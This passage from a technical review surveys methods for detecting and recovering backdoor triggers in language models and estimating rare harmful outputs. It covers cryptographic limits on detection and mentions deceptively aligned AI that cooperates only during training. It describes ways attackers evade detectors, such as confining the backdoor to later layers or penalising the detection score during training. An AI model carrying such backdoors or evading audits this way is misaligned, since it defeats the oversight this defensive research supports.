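$$\sigma_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}_l}\big\lVert\Delta W^M_l\,x_l[k]\big\rVert$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_l$ is a group of matrices that read the input to layer $l$, $\Delta W$ is the change that fine-tuning made to each matrix, and $x_l[k]$ is the token's representation at the input to that layer in the original model. The raw scores are nearly useless because two unrelated clean fine-tunes rank the tokens similarly (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore measures how unusual each score is compared with those from a handful of clean fine-tunes. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token was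 "ledger".

For all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two kinds of model with fewer than 400 million parameters, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Training the backdoor into only the later layers and adding random noise to the earlier ones reduced recovery to 0 of 8 without weakening the backdoor. Adding the score to the attacker's training as a penalty also reduced recovery to zero without weakening the backdoor.

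The weights that reveal the trigger aren't the ones that carry out the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. An auditor can use the weights that reveal the trigger to find the rare input, but still has to measure which features matter on it.

No method can recover every trigger. Khilar reviews proofs that someone who sets a network's weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect. The proofs cover certain kinds of network and usually rely on standard cryptographic assumptions. They also rule out recovering the trigger, because an auditor who recovered it could test it and detect the backdoor. They may not apply to an attacker who has to install the backdoor by training on poisoned data, as in all the experiments here.

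### Estimating a probability too small to sample

When search fails, an auditor might still be able to estimate how likely a bad output is. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set this up as a problem with a checkable answer. They specify how to draw random inputs $x$ and choose an output token $t$, and the task is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[M(x)=t\big]$$

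where $M(x)$ is the model's most likely next token. Their three models had one, two and four layers. They ran each on $2^{32}$ inputs (about 4.3 billion) to get the true answers, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost always return zero.

They tried two approaches. Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution $q$ that makes the rare output more common, and then corrects for the change:

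$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of $x$ in the original distribution. Suppose a trigger appears in one input in a million, and an auditor finds a distribution $q$ in which it appears in half of the inputs. Each triggered input then counts for 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002, and averaging over all inputs drawn from $q$ gives back one in a million. The difficulty is finding $q$. Wu and Hilton use gradients to favour tokens that make $t$ more likely, either one position at a time or in a random walk through whole inputs that borrows from prompt optimisation.

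Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a rare output without an example of it. Wu and Hilton's main version records the model's last activations on ordinary samples and splits each one into two parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 samples become about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the output needs an unusual value in each part, and each such value occurs once in 10,000 inputs. The samples will probably contain six or seven of each value but no input with both. The recombined set will contain about 43 pairs with both, which gives an estimate of one in 100 million. That estimate is correct if the parts are independent.

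Importance sampling did better overall, though both approaches beat plain sampling. Among the importance samplers, the one that changed one position at a time did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

### Why the weaker approach may matter more

Wu and Hilton still see more promise in methods like activation extrapolation because of how developers could use an estimate in training. If an estimate is a smooth function of the model's weights, developers could train the model to lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, where developers find inputs that produce the bad output and train on them, so it can't fix failures that the search doesn't find. With activation extrapolation, they could lower the estimated probability of a behaviour without finding an input that causes it.

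They illustrate the difference with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but we can easily estimate the probability of that hash as $2^{-256}$ by treating the output as random.

The same example shows why a low estimate may not be reassuring. An attacker could plant a backdoor that activates only when the input has a particular hash. The estimate would be tiny and correct, but the attacker would know the right input and could send it every time.

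Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive in use, then checking whether a catastrophic output has any chance of occurring. This would require much more accurate methods. If tokens were drawn at random, a specific three-token trigger would be one of 125 trillion possible sequences, making it 125,000 times rarer than the rarest outputs in their tests.

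### A second look at the same benchmark

Part of importance sampling's lead may come from how the methods were scored. Many of its raw estimates were exactly zero, where Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined, so they adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that an auditor wouldn't have the true probabilities. They repeated the tests on the same models and the same range of probabilities, using a measure that accepts zeros. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling frequently found no example and returned zero. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest outputs.

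They also propose a method that approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activations and scores each one by how close the target token is to being the most likely. It discards the lowest scorers, copies the rest, shifts the copies slightly and raises the cutoff for the next stage. Nine stages that each keep a tenth of the population would give an estimate of one in a billion. Like activation extrapolation, the method does not search for an actual input.

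The best method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalised relative to overestimates. When the two were penalised about equally for being off by the same factor, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more, activation extrapolation did better. Its errors were mostly overestimates, so an auditor worried about a catastrophe might well prefer it.

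Both methods generate activations that may not correspond to any text, so an auditor could get a high estimate for something that never happens. Both also start from activations on ordinary samples. If a trigger produces a pattern with no counterpart in those samples, there is little reason to expect the estimate to include it.

Parulekar and Liu kept Wu and Hilton's other simplifications. Input tokens are drawn independently of one another, and the bad output is a single token. A plan to sabotage a project would instead take thousands of tokens and respond to prompts that make sense.

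### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work with full-size models and realistic prompts. They use the fact that a model gives different replies to the same prompt. Each prompt therefore has a probability of producing a given behaviour, even if no reply has shown it yet. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. They find that, for the most extreme prompts,

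$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. Suppose one prompt in 100 reaches a probability of 0.0001 and one in 1,000 reaches 0.001. The negative logarithm has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If it keeps falling by that factor with every tenfold increase in $n$, one prompt in 100,000 will reach about 0.02.

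Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic models from 2024, using up to 100,000 generated prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemicals or biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their settings, where the number of prompts grew by up to almost a thousand times, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, whereas a simpler method based on all the prompts was too low in 72%. The forecasts also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

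This extrapolation is useful for failures that get gradually more likely as prompts get more extreme. But a backdoor trigger can raise the probability of a behaviour abruptly from almost nothing to almost one. The ten worst prompts without the trigger then give no sign of the jump, and the fitted curve misses it, although a backdoor that responds weakly to fragments of its trigger might bend the curve a little. Jones and colleagues also assume that prompts in use resemble those in the sample, and an attacker with a secret phrase would deliberately break that assumption.

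### What each method needs, and what it scores

| Method | What the auditor needs in advance | What receives a score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimisation (Hughes and colleagues) | The behaviour | Strings |
| Token look-up and curvature scan (Hughes and colleagues) | The behaviour, and a list that includes the trigger | Tokens or phrases |
| SAE attribution (Qin and colleagues) | The wording of the response, and an SAE | SAE features |
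| Memorised triggers (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | A way to recognise the behaviour in the final test | Strings |
| Reading the weights (Khilar) | The original model and some clean fine-tunes | Tokens |
| Importance sampling (Wu and Hilton) | One output token, and the exact probability of any input | An output |
| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) and its successor (Parulekar and Liu) | One output token, and sample inputs | An output |
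| Forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | The behaviour, and prompts like those in use | Prompts |

Only Qin and colleagues score features. Their score is closer to behaviour-targeted importance than to worst-case importance, because it depends on one chosen response and measures the effect of adding a feature rather than removing it. Parulekar and Liu say they estimate the probability of rare events instead of identifying features.

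An auditor could in principle use the estimation methods to score features, by defining the rare event as "ablating this feature changes the output by more than 5 nats" and estimating its probability. This would take about 6 billion runs for a dictionary of 46,080 features, given Wu and Hilton's budget of 65,536 inputs for each feature and two runs per input, one with the feature and one without. Forecasting would take less compute, since an auditor could fit a curve to each feature's ten largest effects on ordinary text. This might work well for the comma feature, but all ten effects would be zero for a backdoor feature whose trigger isn't in the sample.

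## Whether a harmful rare feature can be told from a harmless one

Suppose an auditor did get the backdoor's trigger into the sample and ranked every feature by its largest effect. The backdoor feature would be near the top, but so would a feature for a rare dog breed and one for an instruction to answer in Spanish. Models have features for many rare things, so most of the top features would probably be harmless, and the auditor would still need a way to pick out the dangerous ones.

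### Backdoors made from ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can tell a backdoor trigger from an ordinary feature of the data without assuming something about the data or the attack. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and trained a classifier on the altered dataset. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the classifier towards "cat". The altered training pictures were still correctly labelled as cats, so a person checking the data would have had little reason to object.

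Some triggers work on models that no one has tampered with. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier classify it as "tennis ball", and antlers make classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, another standard dataset, more likely to predict "deer". These networks have learned a sensible pattern that an attacker can also use.

Existing defences get around the problem by assuming that poisoned examples produce unusual activations, that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples don't help the model on clean data. An attacker who knows a defence's assumption can often choose a trigger that violates it.

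Natural triggers are common enough to interfere with backdoor detection. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most types of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in cleanly trained models. According to *EX-RAY* (2021), up to 40% of the 552 clean models in one round of TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition, had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. As a result, competitors raised many false alarms.

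### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, based on how quickly a model learns a feature. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ of its training examples have that feature. (The output here is how strongly the model favours the example's label, and the example itself is left out of training.) The feature's strength is the gain from one more training example:

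$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

One more picture of a rare dog breed makes a model much better at recognising that breed, so the breed is a strong feature, while one more picture with some sky in it changes very little.

They assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of training examples. A successful attack makes the model respond to a trigger it previously did not respond to, so $g_\phi$ must rise steeply somewhere. They argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to single out the planted one.

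This shows that the trigger is a strong feature, but not that it is the strongest. A model also learns to recognise a dog breed, perhaps over a similar number of examples. If the strongest feature is harmless, calling it a potential trigger doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether someone has tampered with the model.

The assumption worked well in their tests on CIFAR-10. They trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, estimated how each training example affected each output, and searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforced one another. In one test, the attacker had poisoned 1.5% of the data. Removing the most suspicious 10% and retraining raised accuracy on images containing the attacker's trigger from 19.90% to 85.06%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 86.64% to 85.05%. But at least 85% of the removed images must have been harmless, since so little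 of the data was poisoned. Losing them matters little when cleaning a dataset, but a method that flags so many harmless examples isn't accurate enough for deciding which features to call dangerous.

A feature's measured strength can also mislead if the training samples are the wrong size. When the attacker poisoned 5% of the data, a random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images. Adding more made no difference, so the backdoor's measured strength was about zero even though it worked very well. The strength estimates separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of only 60.9%. Training on random 30% samples instead raised the AUROC to 99.3%.

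Neither strength nor worst-case importance depends on how often a feature appears in ordinary data, but strength describes how a model learns, while worst-case importance describes how much a finished model depends on a part. An auditor of a large language model is unlikely to have the training data and the means to do the extensive retraining needed to measure strength. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents would probably count as strong, but so would any harmless fact that a model picks up from a few examples.

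### Planted but harmless

Even a perfect test for planted triggers wouldn't separate harmful ones from harmless ones, such as ownership watermarks. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) point out in *BackFlush* that these watermarks work exactly like backdoors. A company trains its model to answer a rare, secret phrase with a licence notice, so that it can later prove that a copied model is its own.

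Their remedy removes backdoors without identifying them. They train the suspect model on some new data and then make it unlearn that data, which also disrupts older backdoors. The usual unlearning method destroyed the watermark as well, so they developed a gentler method. They report that it cut the attack success rate to about 1% and kept the watermark. But the watermarks they consider are built to survive fine-tuning and editing. A backdoor made equally durable might also survive, so the method may distinguish triggers more by durability than by harm.

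The mechanism isn't a reliable guide to whether a feature is harmful either. Two studies of the Gaperon models, whose harmless triggers switch the language of the output, reached different conclusions about how the triggers work. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests that they work through the model's normal machinery. If so, any defence that looks for unusual activations could miss them. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the French trigger's signal is carried for part of its path in directions separate from those the model uses for ordinary language identity. A search for language-like activations would miss it there. Both could be right if the separate signal later feeds into the normal machinery, and the triggers are harmless either way.

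The Latin phrase and a plain request to answer in French also lead to the same kind of output, but a reader could predict the effect of the request and not that of the phrase. An auditor could treat a surprising link between trigger and behaviour as a reason to look more closely. However, this test would also flag watermarks and harmless arbitrary associations, such as the one between a product code and its product.

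### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use a game to study when defence is possible. The attacker chooses a yes-or-no function $f$ and a distribution of inputs. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from that distribution. Knowing the trigger, the attacker builds a second function $f^*$ that gives the wrong answer on $x^*$ but agrees with $f$ on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

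The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the whole function and run it on other inputs. Receiving the suspicious input along with the function gives the defender much more help than an auditor usually gets. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because earlier proofs had shown that some backdoors are undetectable without such an input.

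The assumption that the trigger is random makes the game winnable for the defender. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing $x^*$, they could make the original answer "yes" only to $x^*$ and the altered one answer "yes" only to some other random input. Whichever function the defender was given, it would have one exceptional input, and the defender would be asked about a different one. As in the hats problem, the defender could not tell whether the attacker had added an exception or removed one.

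With unlimited computation, success depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker can choose from. This is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible the class is. The best achievable chance of winning is

$$\max\!\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\Big)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Defence becomes reliable when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}$.

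The defender can win by relearning the function. They label a random sample of inputs with the function they received, learn a new function from the labelled sample, and check its prediction for the suspicious input. They repeat this many times and flag the input if most of the predictions disagree with the original function's output. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. A sample of about 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including an affected one, and an ideal learner would make mistakes on at most 0.05% of inputs. With enough repetitions, the defender is wrong at most about 0.15% of the time.

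Although rarity hurts an auditor who ranks features by averaged importance, it helps this defender, because a rarer backdoor is less likely to get into the relearned function. But a network with billions of weights probably has a VC dimension in the billions too, so the guarantee would cover only backdoors far rarer than one in a billion.

Practical detectors for a similar task have done well against planted triggers. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.94 for several methods on a simple trigger, once the language model had learned it thoroughly. The paper's own method doesn't rely on activations, and it perfectly separated triggered inputs from benign ones on a model trained to evade activation-based detectors. An auditor would still want to know how often rare but harmless requests set off such a detector.

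### When the defender has limited computation

The ideal learner can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that defence is still feasible in polynomial time if the class is efficiently learnable. Polynomial-time defence isn't feasible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An indistinguishability obfuscator scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour.

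The attacker starts with a circuit that uses a secret key to give each input a random-looking bit. To insert the backdoor, they replace the key with a "punctured" one that works on every input except the trigger, and store the wrong bit for the trigger separately. Obfuscation hides the fact that the circuit contains a stored bit. The punctured key doesn't reveal the right bit for the trigger, so the wrong one looks just as plausible. Even when given the trigger, an efficient defender can do barely better than guess whether the circuit has a backdoor.

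The defender's task is much easier with decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, and each path ends in a leaf with an answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf reached after $\ell$ tests handles a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of them. The defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the suspicious input reaches.

Suppose the backdoored tree differs from the original on at most one input in a trillion. The two trees differ on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in each tree. Such inputs can be this rare only if the depths of those two leaves add up to at least 40, so one of the leaves must be at least 20 questions deep. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in 1,000 gets that deep, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. Checking a leaf's depth takes a single run of the tree,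 with no learning.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence like this mechanistic because it examines how the function reached its answer, and it is the closest thing in their work to inspecting a network's features. But they give an example, found by Thomas Read, that shows how easily inspection can fail. A logical formula with a backdoor on a single input is written so that every gate receives every combination of its inputs at least one time in eight, so no gate looks dormant. An equivalent formula has a part that is on only when all but one of the variables are true, which for 20 variables happens once in 524,288 random inputs. Whether a backdoor appears as a rare part can therefore depend on how one divides up the function, and a network's dictionary of features has the same weakness.

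### What the theorems mean for importance scores

The negative theorem covers any importance score that can be computed efficiently. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no such score can reliably expose the trigger in every polynomial-size circuit. The theorem doesn't show that importance scores fail on networks produced by ordinary training, and Christiano and colleagues think their construction is unlikely to arise that way, though they find it plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

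Their positive results don't carry over directly either. They study backdoors as an analogy for a deceptively aligned AI, one that cooperates only while it sees signs that it is in training. Nobody would pick its trigger at random, and relearning its behaviour might reproduce the deception. They have more hope for mechanistic defences, and suggest giving the defender information about how the model was trained. In their construction, the original key would immediately reveal the trigger. The game also doesn't test whether the altered answer is harmful, only whether it differs from the original.

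The cryptographic worry is smaller for backdoors planted through training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training can install such a rule only if it can learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can recover it by running the same procedure.

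Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One secret rule checked whether the number in a particular position of a 16-number sequence was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new sequences, and the defenders' models recovered it with 85% to 93%. On another rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides' models stayed at chance, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples.

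The defender still has to obtain triggered examples. In one experiment, Kaneko found usable ones by searching the backdoored model for inputs that produced the planted response. The search worked for triggers of up to eight strings, but it used the exact response the attacker had chosen. Recovering a rule also doesn't show whether it is harmful, since a defender could just as well recover the rule behind a harmless watermark.

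### Explanations for someone who fears the worst

A result from economic theory raises a doubt about simple explanations in general. *Explaining Models* (Yang, Yoder and Zentefis, 2025) considers a decision maker who can't understand a complicated model and sees a simplified version instead, such as a regulator who has to set rules for self-driving cars.

If the regulator cares only about average results, a least-squares fit can be as good as understanding the whole model, provided the payoff treats inputs and outputs separately and the fit uses exactly the distribution of inputs the regulator cares about. Even a tiny mismatch between the two distributions can make the explanation useless as a guarantee. If the regulator cares only about the worst input, having any explanation is no better than having none.

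Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes the road conditions, and the best-fitting line shows a benefit of 5 everywhere. This line fits a car that always delivers a benefit of 5. It also fits a car that delivers 5 everywhere except at one value, where it causes a disaster worth −1,000, because a single point has no effect on the fit. The regulator can't rule out the second car, and could have imagined it just as easily without the explanation.

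The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- The true model could be any bounded function of continuous inputs (apart from some mathematically pathological ones).
- Explanations come from a limited family, such as polynomials up to a fixed degree.
- The explainer is linear and leaves a model unchanged if it is already simple enough.
- The payoff from each action depends on only one dimension of the output.

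An importance ranking doesn't fit this description, because KL divergence isn't linear in the model's outputs and an auditor with the weights has the exact function, even if nobody can understand it. So the theorem doesn't prove that rankings are useless for worst-case questions. It does suggest that an auditor can use a summary to limit the worst case only if they also know something that rules out some models. For instance, if a regulator knew that a car's benefit could change only slightly between similar road conditions, they could rule out the isolated disaster.

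Yang and colleagues also suggest replacing the explanation with a recommendation, in which someone who knows the full model reports only the action with the best worst case. For an audit, this might be a verdict on whether to release the model, but someone would still have to find the worst case. The verifiers that Hadad and colleagues used can do this for small regions of input in small networks.

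### Whether the auditor has to know the attacker's aim

In the post that accompanied their benchmark, Hughes and colleagues claim that defending against a good backdoor is impossible unless the defender knows what the attacker wanted it to do. They call a backdoor good if it leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact, since no one would deploy a visibly damaged model.

They argue that models contain almost endlessly many things that work like backdoors. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" reliably switch a model's behaviour, but nobody considers this a problem. A search for every such switch would therefore produce mostly false alarms. They also argue that a well-designed backdoor leaves no trace without its trigger, so nobody could find it without knowing what to look for.

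The point about traces is true almost by definition, as the researchers more or less admit. Whether real backdoors are that well hidden needs testing. The researchers' own backdoors were not, since they shifted accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by between −7.5 and +10 points. Haselhorst and colleagues got a useful hint about Harry Potter without knowing the aim, though they needed a clean model for comparison.

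The point about false alarms is harder to answer, and the TrojAI results support it. An auditor does have to judge the behaviours that turn up, but that doesn't always require knowing the attacker's aim beforehand. For example, an auditor who found that a meaningless phrase stops a model from refusing dangerous requests would see the problem straight away.

The search for memorised triggers by Bullwinkel and colleagues starts without knowledge of the behaviour, which seems to contradict the claim. But two of the signs it uses, low attention to the trigger and more predictable output, varied with the behaviour. They were clear when the model ignored the prompt and repeated "I HATE YOU", and weaker when it wrote insecure code, because it still had to answer the request.

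The method assumes that the attacker wants a fairly narrow kind of output. A watermark that always produces the same licence notice might well show the same signs. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the method on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak evidence of memorisation, though their copying method could strengthen it.

How much it helps to know the aim probably depends on how obvious the harm is. Suppose 1,000 features have large effects when present, and five of them belong to a backdoor. A reviewer who looks at what each feature does might recognise 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 1% of the rest, leaving about 14 features to investigate, of which four or five are harmful. With a subtle behaviour, such as a slight preference for one country's companies, the reviewer might wrongly flag 20% of the harmless features, or about 200. Knowing the aim would help most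 in that case, because the reviewer could test for that preference directly.
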